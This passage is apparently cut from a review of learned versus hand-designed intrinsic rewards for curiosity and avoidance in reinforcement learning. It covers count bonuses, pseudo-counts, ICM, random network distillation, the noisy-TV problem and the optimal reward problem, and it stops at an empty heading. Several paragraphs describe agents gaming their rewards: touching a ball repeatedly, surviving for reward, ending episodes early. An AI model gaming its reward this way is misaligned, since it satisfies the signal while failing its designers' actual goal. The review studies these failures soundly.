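# Replacing hand-designed rewards for curiosity and avoidance with learned reward functions: methods, evidence and failures

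## What it would mean to learn curiosity and avoidance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a board game, a physics simulation or a small grid of squares. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later.

The reward that defines a task often gives an untrained agent little to learn from. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, the agent receives nothing for almost every step. When there are several sources of reward, it may keep returning to a modest one and never find a better one. Designers therefore add exploration bonuses for reaching new or unpredictable situations, and penalties for situations that turn out badly, and write both by hand. The bonuses produce behaviour that researchers call curiosity,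 and the penalties produce avoidance. Both terms describe only what the agent does and don't imply that it feels anything.

An optimisation process can also find the extra reward, for example by training many agents on different candidate rewards and keeping those that help them at the task. A reward learned this way may not produce curiosity and avoidance where they are useful. Even if it does, it may stop helping agents at the task.

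### States, policies and returns

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the basic loop in general form. At each time step the environment is in some state, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state. In the easiest case the agent sees the whole state, but in a maze it may see only what is in front of it, so many places look alike. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each available action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and learning means changing the network's parameters.

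The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. This gives the agent a slight incentive to reach the reward sooner. If γ is 0, the agent considers only the next reward.

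Policy gradient methods, a common family of learning algorithms, make an action more probable when a high return follows it and less probable when a low return does. They have access only to the reward, not to the designer's intentions, so changing the reward changes what the same agent learns with the same algorithm. Every attempt to shape behaviour through an extra reward relies on this effect.

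An episode is one attempt at the task, ending when the agent reaches an end state or runs out of time. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) uses the word lifetime for all the episodes through which one agent learns, from a randomly initialised policy to the end of its training. Return can be measured over an episode or over a lifetime. Spending an episode on trying something unknown may lower that episode's return but raise the lifetime return.

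This is an example of the exploration-exploitation trade-off, in which the agent must choose between an action it already knows to be good and one that might teach it something. The crudest remedy is to make the agent act at random a small fraction of the time. Murphy notes that the agent can then dither, continually switching between plans. Random actions are also not aimed at the facts the agent is missing. An extra reward can, at least in principle, direct the agent towards them.

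### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" reward come from psychology. Harry Harlow argued in 1950 that rhesus monkeys must have a drive to manipulate things, since they would work for hours at mechanical puzzles without any reward. Barto, Singh and Lewis explain in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that, in everyday terms, intrinsic motivation makes someone do a thing "for its own sake", while extrinsic motivation needs an outside reward.

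That definition is harder to apply to machines than it seems. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out that even in animals, intrinsic and extrinsic rewards can't be separated by whether they come from inside or outside the agent, because all of an animal's reward signals arise in its own body. Food is the standard extrinsic reward, yet its pull depends on hunger, and the monkeys' intrinsic interest depended on a puzzle in front of them. They instead propose a continuum based on how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to success, which for an animal means reproduction.

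Their own grid world illustrates this. Food sits in closed boxes, and an agent's success is the amount of food it eats over its life. Opening a box makes eating possible but does not itself count towards success. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions on agents in many versions of this world. In the version where food was always available, the best function rewarded the agent for being fed and, by a smaller amount, for having just opened a box. Nobody had specified the reward for opening boxes; it emerged from the search because agents that received it ate more.

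The distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic reward is clearer in engineering than in biology, because an artificial agent has a designer. Zheng and colleagues, following Singh's group, call a reward extrinsic if it defines the task and captures the designer's preferences over the agent's behaviour, and intrinsic if its purpose is to improve how the agent learns. Exploration bonuses and reward functions with parameters found by optimisation are both intrinsic by this definition, but "learned reward" here means only the latter. The extrinsic reward is still the measure of success, so if it doesn't match what the designer wants, even an intrinsic reward that works perfectly will train the agent towards the wrong goal.

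Real agents have limited memory, computation and experience, so they can do better on the extrinsic reward by training on a different reward that fits those limits. An agent without these limits would have no need for a different reward.

### Three objects in a room

Random ABC, a grid world from the 2020 paper by Zheng and colleagues, is small enough to work out on paper. The agent can move up, down, left or right in a single five-by-five room that contains three objects, A, B and C. Reaching an object gives the agent that object's extrinsic reward and ends the episode. If the agent reaches none of them, the episode ends after 10 steps. A lifetime lasts 50 episodes.

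At the start of each lifetime, the environment draws a new reward for each object uniformly at random. A's reward lies between −1 and 1, B's between −0.5 and 0, and C's between 0 and 0.5. These values stay fixed until the lifetime ends, and a new agent starts without access to them.

B's reward is never above zero and C's is never below zero, so B cannot be better than C in any lifetime, and an agent learns nothing useful by trying it. A good agent therefore avoids B from the first episode to the last.

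A and C are harder. An agent that always takes C earns 0.25 an episode on average. An agent that always takes A earns nothing on average, since A's gains and losses cancel. But A is the better object in 37.5% of lifetimes, and then it can be much better. Suppose that C pays c in some lifetime. A pays more than c with probability (1 − c)/2, and an agent that knew both values and took the larger would earn on average

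$$\int_{-1}^{c} \frac{c}{2}\,da + \int_{c}^{1} \frac{a}{2}\,da = \frac{(1+c)^2}{4}$$

Averaged over all values of c between 0 and 0.5, this comes to 0.396 per episode. Knowing which of the two objects is better therefore yields about 0.146 more per episode than the safe habit of taking C.

The agent has to give up some expected reward early on to gain that knowledge. As a benchmark, Zheng and colleagues hand-wrote a strategy that goes to A in the first episode, to C in the second, and to the better of the two in the other 48. The first visit to A earns zero on average, 0.25 less than a visit to C, and in half of all lifetimes A's reward is negative. After three episodes the strategy has an expected total of 0.65, compared with 0.75 for an agent that always goes to C. It moves ahead in the fourth episode and stays ahead. The table gives the expected extrinsic reward of several strategies,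 ignoring discounting and assuming that the agent always reaches its target object.

| Behaviour | Average per episode | Total over 50 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | −0.25 | −12.5 |
| Always A | 0 | 0 |
| A and C by turns, for ever | 0.125 | 6.25 |
| Always C | 0.25 | 12.5 |
| A, then C, then the better one | 0.385 | 19.25 |
| The better one from the start | 0.396 | 19.8 |

Zheng and colleagues treat their hand-written strategy as an upper bound, but a slightly better one exists. If A's reward turns out to be above 0.5, C cannot match it, so visiting C in the second episode is a waste. Skipping that visit in those lifetimes adds 0.125 to the expected total. The hand-written strategy was therefore not quite optimal even in a room with three objects, though the difference is too small to matter for judging a learned reward.

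Individual lifetimes vary a good deal around these averages. In the paper's example lifetime, A gives a reward of 0.2, B −0.5 and C 0.1. Over 50 episodes, always choosing C yields 5.0 and the benchmark strategy yields 9.9. If A's reward had been −1, the benchmark strategy would have finished 1.1 behind always choosing C. Curiosity about A is a good policy on average, even though it is a bad one in many individual lifetimes, so only experience of the whole range of rewards can show that it is worthwhile.

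### Behaviour and purpose

Random ABC lets us state both doubts about learned rewards precisely. The doubt about behaviour is whether agents trained on a learned reward try A and C early, settle on the better one and avoid B, without anyone having written those rules. We can check this by counting visits. The doubt about purpose is whether those agents earn more extrinsic reward over their lifetimes than they otherwise would, and whether they still do when something about the world changes.

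An agent can show curiosity or avoidance without earning much reward. One that alternates between A and C forever looks curious, but earns half as much as an agent that never tries A. One that stands in a corner until time runs out avoids B but earns nothing. Hand-designed rewards have the same weakness. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that gets an added reward for touching the ball may learn to touch it, move away and touch it again instead of trying to win.

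A learned reward might avoid this problem, because the process that finds it can measure the extrinsic return and discard rewards that lead to endless ball-touching. But it can only do this for the situations it trains on.

### Adding to the extrinsic reward or replacing it

"Replacing hand-designed rewards" can mean two different things, and the evidence for one does not automatically hold for the other.

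In the more cautious arrangement the learned reward takes the place of the hand-written bonus and the extrinsic reward stays where it was. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, train the agent's policy on the sum

$$r^{\text{extrinsic}} + \lambda\, r^{\text{learned}}$$

where λ sets the weight of the learned part. Their method adjusts the learned reward itself to increase the extrinsic return alone. In their experiments on Atari video games, where the extrinsic reward was the change in the game's score, they tried six values of λ between 0.003 and 0.05. A recent example of the same arrangement gives the learned part much more weight: Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, adds to the task reward, at a weight of 1.0, an intrinsic reward that a search over twelve numbers selected.

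The bolder arrangement makes the learned reward the agent's only training signal, as Zheng and colleagues did in Random ABC two years after the Atari work. The policy update there uses only the return of the learned reward, but the outer process still uses the extrinsic reward to improve the reward function. The extrinsic reward is also an input to that function, which takes in the agent's whole history, including the reward each object has given so far. Without that input, the function could not assign a higher reward to A in one lifetime and to C in the next. The agent's policy retains information about past episodes only through its learned parameters, so a reward function with a memory can supply information that the agent lacks.

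Whether the learned reward is added to the task reward or replaces it matters most when the learned reward is wrong. Suppose that, in the lifetime where A pays 0.2, B −0.5 and C 0.1, a faulty learned reward gives 0.3 for B and nothing for the other two. Added at a weight of 1, it raises B's total to −0.2, which still leaves A as the best object. At a weight of 0.05, the error on B would have to exceed 14 before B overtook A. If the learned reward is the only training signal, B becomes the best object, and an agent that learns to maximize that signal loses 0.5 in every episode.

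The extrinsic reward also damps a learned reward that is correct. An agent that has settled on C because C reliably gives reward will need a large learned reward to try A, and a small λ may scale that reward down too far. Someone also has to choose λ, which brings back some of the hand-design that learning was supposed to remove. A learned reward that replaces the extrinsic one needs no λ and can send the agent to A at once, even when that means losing extrinsic reward. But everything the agent learns to want within its lifetime, including avoiding B, then has to come through the learned function.

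## The hand-designed rewards to be replaced

A designer can write an exploration bonus in a few lines of code and reuse it in a maze, a video game or a robot simulation. A learned reward takes many training runs to find, so it has to work noticeably better than a hand-written one. Hand-written bonuses leave room for improvement because they fail in ways researchers have known about for decades.

### Counting visits

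The simplest bonus rewards the agent for going where it has seldom been. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, the bonus is

$$b(s) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

where β is a weight that the designer picks. The first visit earns β, the fourth β/2 and the hundredth β/10. The square root comes from statistics. The error in an average of N observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus tracks how uncertain the agent still is. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, explain that in small worlds a bonus of this form puts a provable limit on how far the agent falls short of the best policy. A bonus that shrinks faster, as β/N, carries no such guarantee.

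Random ABC shows how much depends on β. Suppose that in one lifetime A gives a reward of 0.2, B −0.5 and C 0.1, and that the agent tries each object once, then always goes to the object with the highest sum of reward and bonus.

| β | Visits to A, B and C | Extrinsic reward over 50 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48, 1, 1 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 34, 2, 14 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 22, 9, 19 | 1.8 |

Always choosing C would yield 5.0, so an agent with the largest weight, β = 5, does worse than one with no curiosity. Whether a weight is too large depends on the size of the rewards. If every reward in the room were a hundred times bigger, β = 5 would produce the visits in the first row. The smallest weight looks better here than it would in practice, because the example makes the agent try everything once, whatever the weight.

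No choice of β prevents the first visit to B. The counts start at zero in every lifetime, so the bonus for B is as large as the bonus for A, although B is never worth visiting. On average, that visit yields 0.5 less reward than a visit to C. A reward function that carries information from one lifetime to the next could avoid this loss.

### Counting what never comes twice

In a video game the agent rarely sees exactly the same image again, so nearly every count is zero or one. Bellemare and colleagues therefore replaced the count with an estimate. They use a density model, a program that assigns a probability to each image on the basis of the images it has already processed. Let ρ be the probability of an image before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability just afterwards. If the model behaved like a tally of N̂ sightings among n̂ images, then

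$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}$$

and solving for N̂ gives the pseudo-count

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

If the probability rises from 2/100 to 3/101, for example, the pseudo-count is 2. If the probability hardly changes, the model had already learned the image and the pseudo-count is large. An image the agent has never seen can have a positive pseudo-count if it resembles images the agent has seen.

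Bellemare and colleagues tried the bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart and the player crosses rooms full of traps. Most published agents scored close to zero. With a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), the agent learned within 50 million frames to get through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms. They chose the 0.05 by a coarse search.

The designer also has to choose the density model, and that choice determines which images count as similar. In the game Freeway, the pseudo-counts were a fraction of the real visit counts, and the ratio between the pseudo-counts for two places was also wrong. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) adds that the theory only works if the model learns more slowly over time, so the designer has to get the rate of learning right too.

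### Rewarding errors of prediction

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) rewards surprise instead of rarity. Its Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) contains a forward model, a network that predicts the result of the agent's action, and the reward increases with the prediction error.

Predicting the raw image would be a mistake. An agent watching leaves move in a breeze would earn rewards indefinitely, since no model can place every leaf. ICM therefore has a second network, the inverse model, which takes two successive images and guesses which action came between them. For this it needs a summary φ(s) of each image that keeps whatever the action changed, and keeping the leaves would not help. The forward model predicts the next summary, φ̂, and the reward is

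$$r = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

with a scale η that the designer sets.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) computes a curiosity reward without predicting the future. It freezes a network with random parameters and trains a second network to reproduce its output on the images the agent has seen. The frozen network's output has no meaning, but the network has to stay fixed. The reward is the second network's error, which is large for unfamiliar images and falls as the agent sees more images like them.

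Burda and colleagues compared this bonus with two alternatives on six Atari games that are hard to explore. One was PPO, a standard policy gradient algorithm, with no bonus. The other kept their set-up but rewarded errors in predicting the next image's features. The table gives the mean scores at the end of training.

| Game | No bonus | Next-image prediction | Random network distillation | Average human |
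|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

The gains are large in three games and small or absent in the others. Even in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent rarely saves the keys it needs to finish the first level. The level has four keys and six doors, each key opens one door, and the player must save two keys for the last two doors. Opening a nearer door brings an immediate reward, and the bonus for holding back is too small to offset it.

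Pseudo-counts, ICM and random network distillation are hand-designed rewards in the sense used here, even though each contains a model that learns. Training improves the model's predictions without measuring whether the agent's extrinsic return increases. The designer chose to reward rare or unpredictable things, and more data won't change that choice. In a task where novelty is worthless, the agent still receives the bonus until the model learns to predict what the agent encounters.

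### Penalties for bad events

Hand-designed rewards for avoidance are cruder than those for curiosity. The designer chooses an event, such as falling into a pit or losing a life, and subtracts a fixed amount from the reward each time it happens.

Choosing the size of a penalty requires detailed knowledge of the task. Consider a maze that gives a reward of 1 at the exit, 15 steps away, and subtracts 0.01 per step to encourage speed. The time limit is 100 steps, and a pit two steps from the start ends the episode. An agent that hasn't found the exit loses 1.00 by wandering until time runs out but only 0.02 by jumping into the pit, so it learns to jump. To prevent this, the designer must set the penalty for the pit above 0.98. But if the path to the exit runs along the edge of the pit and the agent falls in on one attempt in ten, the penalty can also be too large. With a penalty of 20, trying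 for the exit has an expected return of about −1.24, which is worse than the −1.00 for wandering. The penalty must lie between about 1 and 17.6, and the designer can find this range only by knowing the time limit, the position of the pit and how often the agent falls in.

Agents exploit hand-designed rewards. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues point out that a reward of 1 for each step an agent stays alive is enough for it to get a high score in some Atari games, such as Breakout. If the rewards are negative, the agent tries to end the episode as fast as it can.

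A fixed penalty also works only if the event it punishes is always bad. In Random ABC, a designer who knows the reward ranges can safely penalize B. No fixed penalty suits A, because A is worth avoiding in some lifetimes and is the best object in others.

Curiosity bonuses can also lead agents to avoid danger or to seek it out. In the large-scale study, agents trained on curiosity alone learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict. Agents trained with random network distillation often kept interacting with dangerous objects once they had collected all the rewards they could reliably get. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent jumped back and forth over a moving skull and walked in between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach, so the bonus for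 them stays high. The bonus thus encouraged behaviour that a penalty would discourage.

### Noise that stays interesting

A prediction-error bonus works only if errors shrink with experience. They don't shrink for a fair coin, because even a perfect model can't predict which side will come up, so the agent gets as much reward for the ten-thousandth toss as for the first. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined agent that comes across a television showing static and never leaves. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the problem and a first remedy both date from 1991. The remedy is to reward the decline in the error instead of the error itself, but it has proved computationally demanding for large networks.

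Burda and colleagues tested a curiosity bonus in a maze with nine rooms and a single reward in the room farthest from the start. Agents without the bonus never found the reward, while agents with it typically learned to reach the reward every time. The researchers then added a TV to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents did reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

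One of the two bonuses in that test used ICM's features, which are meant to leave out irrelevant noise. They do leave out noise that has nothing to do with the agent, like the leaves. But when the agent holds the remote control, its actions cause the static, so encoding the static can help the inverse model predict those actions.

Random network distillation should be safer than the next-image bonus, because the frozen network always produces the same output for a given image. The comparison in Montezuma's Revenge supports this. The game program sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so an agent near a doorway couldn't predict which room it would be in next. The agent with the next-image bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, which explains its score of 400.

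*Beyond Surprise* (2023), however, reports the opposite result in a maze where the agent carries the TV and can watch it at any time. The TV produced the highest bonuses for random network distillation as well, and the agent did no better than one without a bonus. This is probably because the answer for each image of static is fixed but the images never repeat, so there is always a new one to get wrong.

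The bonus can also vanish too early. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) reports that the original method depends on a suitable initialisation of the random network and that its signal fades as the second network learns to generalise. Seven years after the original, *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) still adjusted the design by hand, replacing the fixed answers with samples from a distribution to make the bonus more consistent.

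### Whether the bonuses help

A bonus's contribution is hard to judge from published scores because the agents differ in learning algorithm and training length. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) held both constant by adding each bonus to the same agent, Rainbow, and training it for 200 million frames. Each bonus was tuned on Montezuma's Revenge. The baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes a random action.

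In Montezuma's Revenge the bonuses clearly beat the baseline. Pseudo-counts from 2016 reached about 5,000 points, and no newer bonus scored higher. On five of six hard games, though, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy, and in Gravitar ε-greedy scored much higher. In games that are easy to explore, pseudo-counts lowered the score in all but Seaquest, while ICM and random network distillation only matched the baseline. An earlier paper, *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015), found that its prediction-error bonus lowered the score in Q*bert. After a drastic change in the game, the predictor was wrong about almost everything, so almost every state earned a similar bonus.

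The benchmark is somewhat unfair to random network distillation. Ali Taïga and colleagues used only its formula, without other techniques that the original paper had found important, and trained for about a tenth as many frames. A longer run might well reveal differences between the methods. But they explain the flat results convincingly. Researchers had classed these games as hard because an older agent failed at them, and a better learning algorithm makes much of the progress that earlier papers credited to the bonus.

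Burda and colleagues note that the size of a prediction error varies greatly between environments and during training, which makes the bonus hard to weight. To keep the bonus on one scale, they divide it by a running estimate of the spread of its returns. They also had to discount the two kinds of reward differently, because raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved results when applied to the extrinsic reward but worsened them when applied to the bonus.

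If an agent with a learned reward outperforms one with no bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, that is only weak evidence that the learned reward is good. The agent should also outperform one with a hand-designed bonus tuned with similar effort, using the same learning algorithm and the same amount of experience. Several hand-designed bonuses reduce performance on tasks where exploration is easy, and a learned reward should at least avoid this.

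### An alarm that may never ring

Better tuning can't help if the bonus favours the wrong experience. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) studies this with a machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. If it inspects, it learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring, and the machine's display stays off. If it plays, the display stays on and responds to each button press with a digit that the agent controls and a colour that depends on a fair coin. The agent knows this rule from the start, so it has nothing to learn from the display. It can observe the alarm in both modes.

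Viteri and colleagues compare two ways of acting by whether the records from one could be used to reproduce the records from the other. An agent that inspects can imitate the display by tossing its own coins. An agent that plays can't work out whether the alarm will ever ring, because after any finite silence it may still ring later or never. The agent can only guess, with an error of one half. Inspecting is therefore strictly better exploration, yet several familiar objectives favour playing.

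The first reward is the count bonus, with β = 1, and the machine has four possible readings. After inspecting, the agent sees almost only zeros, and the bonus for zero keeps shrinking. An agent that plays spreads its observations over more readings. Over 64 observations it collects a total bonus of roughly 23, against at most about 16 for an agent that inspects. Viteri and colleagues prove that, in their count model, every policy that maximises the bonus over a horizon of 64 steps or more skips the inspection.

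Rewarding surprise gives the same result. The paper assigns probability one half to an alarm that never rings and halves the probability with each further step of delay. An inspecting agent can expect 3 bits of surprise in total, however long it runs, where one fair coin toss gives one bit. A playing agent can expect 4 bits, plus another for every use of the display. The forecaster in this calculation already knows that the coin is fair, so further learning would not remove the agent's attraction to the display.

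Empowerment rewards an agent according to how much its choice of actions can affect a later observation. A working display responds to the buttons and gives the agent one bit of influence each time, while a blank display gives it none. This objective therefore also favours playing.

Rewards for changes in belief work better. Information gain measures how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about which possible world it is in, and Brier gain does the same with squared probabilities. The agent earns nothing from the coloured digits under either reward. With both, it chooses to inspect over every finite horizon and with every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. Without a discount and over unlimited time, it is indifferent between inspecting and playing. An agent that plays eventually hears any alarm that rings, so its total information gain is also two bits.

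A second example in the paper shows that some measures of belief change can reward an agent for learning less. The agent can learn four unknown bits at once, or learn three of them one after another and never learn the fourth. Information gain correctly favours the first option, with a reward of 4 rather than 3. If the reward is instead the total absolute change in the probabilities, the first option earns only 1.875, while the second earns 1 for each bit, or 3 in total. An agent that maximises this reward therefore chooses the second option.

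Viteri and colleagues also prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds, each with some prior probability, then total information gain and total Brier gain increase with every strict improvement in exploration. Infinite sets of worlds need further conditions, which the alarm violates. The designer therefore has to supply a list of possible worlds with their probabilities, and nobody has such a list for an Atari game.

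These results are about policies that maximise an objective exactly, which an agent in training may never find. They also leave out the task's extrinsic reward. If that reward depended on the display, playing would be the right choice, but all of these objectives would be the same. A search for rewards that measures extrinsic return could take this dependence into account.

### Bonuses in the training of language models

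Designers have recently used these bonuses in training language models to reason. The model writes out a solution to a problem, such as one in mathematics, and a program rewards it if the final answer is correct. Models trained this way tend to settle too early on a few ways of answering, which is the same exploration problem.

In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried converting each solution into a list of numbers, sorting the lists into cells and counting the visits to each cell. Most solutions landed in the same cell or in neighbouring ones, so the counts barely distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

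They then used the model's own probabilities. For a solution of T tokens (words or pieces of words), the bonus is the average surprise

$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$$

where q is the problem and π is the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. Added without restraint, this bonus could teach the model to write improbable nonsense. Dai and colleagues therefore cap it relative to the reward r for the answer:

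$$\tilde r = r + \omega_t \min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\; \alpha B\right)$$

If κ were 4 and ω were 1, a correct answer worth 1 could earn at most 1.25, and a wrong answer worth −1 could earn at most −0.75. Unusual correct answers gain the most, while confident wrong answers keep most of their penalty. The weight ω usually falls during training so that the model explores more early on and less later.

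A second version trains several estimators of the expected reward and gives a bonus where they disagree. Dai and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear setting, this disagreement is equivalent to a count-based bonus but doesn't require dividing the state space into cells.

They report a gain of about 3 points on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, compared with the same training without a bonus. The gain is modest and comes from their own tests. They also had to choose a cap, a scale and a schedule for the weight, while the original count bonus needed only β.

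## What the designer must still specify

When a reward is learned, a search chooses settings like Dai and colleagues' cap, scale and weight schedule. But the designer must still supply the set of candidate reward functions, the tasks to try them on and the score used to rank them.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the search for a reward into an optimisation problem. Take a learning agent, a set of candidate reward functions and a distribution of environments. For each candidate, let fresh copies of the agent live out their lifetimes in environments from that distribution, score each lifetime and average the scores. The optimal reward is the candidate with the highest average. If the parameters w pick out one candidate, then

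$$w^* = \arg\max_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{T\sim p,\;\theta_0\sim\Theta}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\big[F(h)\big]\Big]$$

Here T is a task from the distribution p, θ₀ is the agent's starting policy, and h is the agent's history over a lifetime of learning from the reward with parameters w. The function F scores that history. Singh's group calls this score fitness. Zheng and colleagues use the extrinsic return over the whole lifetime as the score.

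The parameters w affect the score only through what the agent learns to do, so one search, over behaviour, runs inside another, over rewards.

If the extrinsic reward is one of the candidates, the optimal reward must score at least as well. This follows from the definition of a maximum, so it isn't evidence that learned rewards work in practice. It holds only on average, for that agent and that distribution, and only if the search finds the maximum. A search that estimates each average from a few simulated lifetimes may pick a candidate that was merely lucky.

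The 2009 paper tests the idea in a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The corners change from one lifetime to the next. Eating relieves hunger for one step and adds one to the agent's fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. Singh, Lewis and Barto tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. A lifetime lasted 75,000 steps. The best function was this one:

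| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

An agent is hungry almost all the time, so the first row matters most. It contains a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty, although thirst is not part of the score. Every function that beat the best one that ignored thirst had such a penalty, but only a narrow range of penalties worked, and 0.04 worked best. Some functions kept agents free of thirst for much longer, but those agents didn't eat often enough.

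The minus signs in the first row matter too. The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return from each action in each state, and these estimates started close to zero. Under a negative reward, actions the agent has tried soon have lower estimates than untried ones, so it tries the untried ones next. Functions that rewarded eating and gave zero otherwise did very badly, presumably because they lacked this effect. The search's result therefore depends partly on the table's starting values, and the same four numbers might suit another agent less well.

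### Why a limited agent needs a different reward

Given unlimited experience in a world like this, Q-learning converges on the best policy for whatever reward it receives. A reward for eating would be enough to make the agent drink, because it would eventually learn that drinking makes eating possible. The penalty for thirst helps because the agent's lifetime is too short to learn this from the reward for eating alone.

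Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, generalise the point to limits on planning, memory and models of the world. In one experiment a simulated bird looks for a worm in a grid of three dead-end corridors. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other corridors. The bird can see the worm but plans only d steps ahead, and it may need to look as many as eight steps ahead to find a plan that reaches the worm. The candidate rewards have the form

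$$r = \beta_E\,[\text{ate a worm}] + \beta_c\left(1-\frac{1}{c}\right)$$

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The second term pays the bird for doing what it hasn't done recently.

If the worm is six steps away and the bird plans three steps ahead, every plan yields an extrinsic reward of zero, so the bird chooses at random. The recency term makes it search systematically instead. Sorg and colleagues looked for the best reward at each planning depth. At depth 0 the bird acts randomly under any reward, so no reward helps. From depth 8 on, the extrinsic reward already produces the best behaviour. At intermediate depths the best reward helped a great deal, and in some cases the bird did at least as well as a bird that used the extrinsic reward and planned two steps further ahead.

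Singh and colleagues ran a harder version in which the bird could plan without limit but couldn't see the worm until it stood on it. Over 10,000 steps, a bird rewarded only for eating ate 1.1 worms on average, compared with 60.5 for a bird that moved at random. Its model of the world predicted food where it had found food before, so it got stuck. With the best reward, which weighted the recency term almost seven times as heavily as eating, it ate 408.7 worms. Each new worm appears somewhere else, so the bird has to keep exploring all its life. A count bonus that shrinks with every visit would fade while the bird still needed it. The learned reward only partly made up for the bird's limitation. In the experiment by Sorg and colleagues, a bird that kept track of where it had already looked ate about 55% more.

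For some limits on the agent, the best reward produces avoidance. Sorg and colleagues put a dark room of two squares in the middle of a grid, where the bird couldn't tell which square it was on. A bird with the extrinsic reward kept entering the room and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. It ate 0.014 worms per step. The best reward included a large penalty for situations in which the bird's model had been making errors. With that reward, the bird learned to take the longer route around the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 of the best policy that stays out of the room.

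Reward shaping in the strict sense could not have done this, because it adds rewards that speed up learning without changing the optimal policy. Singh and colleagues point out that shaping is of little use when the agent can't reach the optimal policy. The reward then has to make a different policy look best.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward different from the designer's, and their planning experiment is consistent with this. If they are right, a learned reward is specific to the agent it was learned for. For example, a bird with a better memory could walk straight through the dark room, but a strong enough penalty learned for a more forgetful bird would still make it go around.

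### The extrinsic reward

The score is the designer's most important choice, because everything else in the formula serves to raise it. If Singh, Lewis and Barto had scored their agents by the number of steps without thirst, on the theory that an agent with water can look after itself, their search over the same 3,240 candidates would have returned one of the functions under which agents drink and rarely eat. A more thorough search would only have found a better way to keep the agent near the water.

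*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) tested whether simulated organisms could learn without a written score, with natural selection as their only feedback. Its algorithm combined evolution with learning and was more successful than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation. According to Singh and colleagues, this approach differs from the optimal reward problem because it evolves the organism's judgement of how promising a situation is, which an ordinary reinforcement learner has to work out from its rewards. The designer still specifies an outcome by deciding what keeps an organism alive.

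Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether agents can organise themselves through intrinsic rewards alone, with no shared external objective. Such agents may stop too early. For example, an agent rewarded for empowerment can stay in a small area with many reachable states and switch between them. Belikov proposes testing agents in a world with scarce resources, where such habits become unsustainable. This is a research agenda with no results yet. The designer must also still decide which resources run out and how fast, so the proposal moves the specification into the environment, much as Ackley and Littman did.

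### The length of a lifetime

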